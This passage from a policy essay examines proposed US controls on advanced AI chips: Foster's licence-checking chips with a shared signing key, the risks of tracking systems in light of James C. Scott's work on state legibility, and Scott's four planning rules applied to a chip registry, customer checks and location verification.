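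The Chip Security Act would let officials track chips but not control their use. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, wants that control to come later. Reuters reported in 2025 that his original plan was to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill that he and his colleagues introduced required tracking but only a study of licensing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (November 2026) reported that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate each advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting.

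Foster explained the mechanism in a talk to AI safety researchers. Each time a chip started, it would use a timer that its owner could not alter to check for a valid licence, and it would not run without one. The owner might renew the licence every six months, so the chip would not need to be online in between. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster says Nvidia's modules already contain a suitable timer. He is unsure whether an owner could use a debugging mode to skip the check, which would have to be impossible on exported chips.

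Even a secure design would not stop a diverted chip immediately. A chip diverted at a random point in a six-month licence could run for another three months on average. If the chip checked its licence only at start-up, it could run for as long as its new owner avoided restarting it. Monthly licences would cut the average to about two weeks but require six times as many renewals, and a failure of the renewal system would stop honest customers' chips sooner.

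Licensing would also make errors in the location check more harmful. In the earlier example of 10,000 exported chips, 495 chips in permitted locations failed the check even with well-placed servers. With location checks alone, inspectors would waste time on them. If a failed check also blocked license renewal, those chips would stop working.

To keep the United States from controlling every licence, Foster suggests splitting the signing key among six countries so that any four could issue a licence. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The key is hidden in an equation with four unknown numbers, and each country receives one point on its curve. Any four points are enough to work out the equation and recover the key, but three reveal nothing about it. No country could grant or refuse a licence alone, but any three together could block one.

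Foster intends the licence to do more than stop smuggling. He expects that companies with many chips will have to report how they use them, and he calls renewal a "touchpoint" for enforcing this, because a company that stopped reporting would have to explain itself when its licence ran out. His "endgame" is for international AI safety conferences to negotiate the conditions for a licence. A system that began by tracking where chips are would then also control what their owners may do with them.

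This slippery-slope argument is stronger than many because a sponsor of the bill has announced the next step. BIS has also repeatedly responded to workarounds by widening its rules, which suggests the controls will tighten further. In Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode*, the writer Dan Wang describes a similar cycle in China, where people try to escape state control and the state responds by tightening it.

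Tightening isn't inevitable, however. Washington withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, Canada scrapped its long-gun registry, and Foster's bill would need its own majority to pass. Many supporters of export controls would also say that the purpose of tracking chips is to control them, because knowing that a chip is in Shenzhen is of little use to officials who can't act on it. That argument works for a licence that depends only on location. A licence that depended on what the owner computes would need a separate justification, because the records officials would use contain very little information about that.

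### Who is doing the seeing?

Scott wrote mainly about states making their own subjects legible. A registry of chips inside the United States and Malaysia's planned disclosure law would both be examples. People who object can lobby, vote or sue, as the cryptocurrency miners did over the electricity survey. How much these options protect them depends on the country.

Companies also make their customers legible. Nvidia will require neoclouds abroad to run its Fleet Intelligence software, and Lawfare explains that BIS's January 2026 rule requires exporters to attest that their Chinese customers check their own customers. For a company, simplification has to be profitable, so Nvidia will probably monitor customers most closely where it risks a penalty and less closely where it risks only losing a sale. A customer's main protection is being able to buy elsewhere, which helps little while one company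 dominates the market.

Information may also lose its meaning as it passes between companies and their software. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* warns that automated systems can make the world legible to a machine or to somebody else, but not to the person in charge. For example, a BIS officer who received only a "location confirmed" message from Nvidia could not tell whether it was based on a reply from a nearby server or on the customer's word.

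Rival states can agree to make their weapons legible to each other. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia marked every long-range missile and heavy bomber with its own identifier, exchanged lists of them twice a year, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side. That is nearly a registry with random checks. Neither country was too weak to resist the other, so Scott's fear of a helpless society did not apply between them. The arrangement's weakness was that either country could leave. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A chip treaty would have the same weakness and a further difficulty, because governments would be consenting on behalf of the companies and laboratories that own the machines, and these owners might not agree.

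BIS's cloud rule fits none of these patterns well. The US government uses American suppliers to collect information about the customers of foreign cloud companies whose governments have signed no treaty about it. Those companies can refuse to answer the questions and do without the chips. Their customers have less choice, and may never learn that a supplier has passed on their names.

### Four rules for planners

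Scott ends his book with four rules of thumb that, in words Schansblog (2018) quotes, could "make development planning less prone to disaster". Planners should take small steps, because they cannot know the consequences in advance. They should favour measures that others can easily undo. They should plan on surprises, for instance by preparing land so that it can grow any of several crops. And they should plan on human inventiveness, assuming that people who join a project later will know enough to improve it. The rules would ask different things of each scheme:

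| Rule | Chip registry | KYC duty | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Begin with new chips of one or two models | Begin with very large rentals | Begin in one region, with no penalties |
| Reversibility | Set an end date and delete old entries | Delete customer files after a fixed time | Use software that owners can remove |
| Surprises | Let officials add new chip types without rebuilding the database | Review the threshold every year | Accept several methods, including inspection |
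| Inventiveness | Let holders correct entries and report faults | Let operators propose better checks | Pay outsiders to try to defeat it |

Scott believes planners start out ignorant, so his first rule is to "take a small step, stand back, observe" before planning the next (quoted in Working Library's *Take small steps*). BIS did the opposite with its cloud rule, which took effect worldwide before anyone could comment. Huizenga's text for the Chip Security Act leaves more room for trials, since the Commerce Department could vary the method by region.

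A trial can still mislead if its conditions are too good. Scott complains that agricultural researchers tested crops on tidy experimental plots that could not represent the variety of real fields. Testing a location check only at well-connected data centres would repeat this mistake, so officials should include sites with slow or indirect connections. They could also test Foster's idea of putting a small trusted device, perhaps a locked-down iPhone, inside each data centre. A chip that answered the device within 10 microseconds could be at most 1.5 kilometres away, and public internet delays would not matter. Officials would then have to make sure nobody had moved or tampered with the device.

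The bill's flexibility has changed between versions. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the act became law, which could have tied officials to what existed then. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the bill does not mandate a specific technology and allows on-site audits of offline data centres. This flexibility follows Scott's advice about surprises, but it also lets a dishonest operator choose which method to exploit.

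Inventive people will work against a scheme as well as for it. Schneier on Security mentions Amazon drivers who hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's system. Operators who want honest records would probably notice a fault in a registry before officials did, but they will report it only if doing so doesn't count as an admission of guilt. A registry therefore needs to let operators correct entries without penalty, with limits so that smugglers can't use corrections to explain away missing chips.

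Reversibility is the hardest rule to apply, because people disagree about which mistake would be permanent. A registry can be closed and a database deleted, but a licence check built into every chip would be difficult to remove and tempting to extend. Scher and colleagues think that building an AI far more capable than people is the step nobody could undo, so to them a slow and partial start is also risky. Scott's advice favours caution but doesn't settle which danger is greater. A registry of new chips, with an end date and no power to switch anything off, would be a reasonable start on either view, though Scher and colleagues would consider it far from enough.
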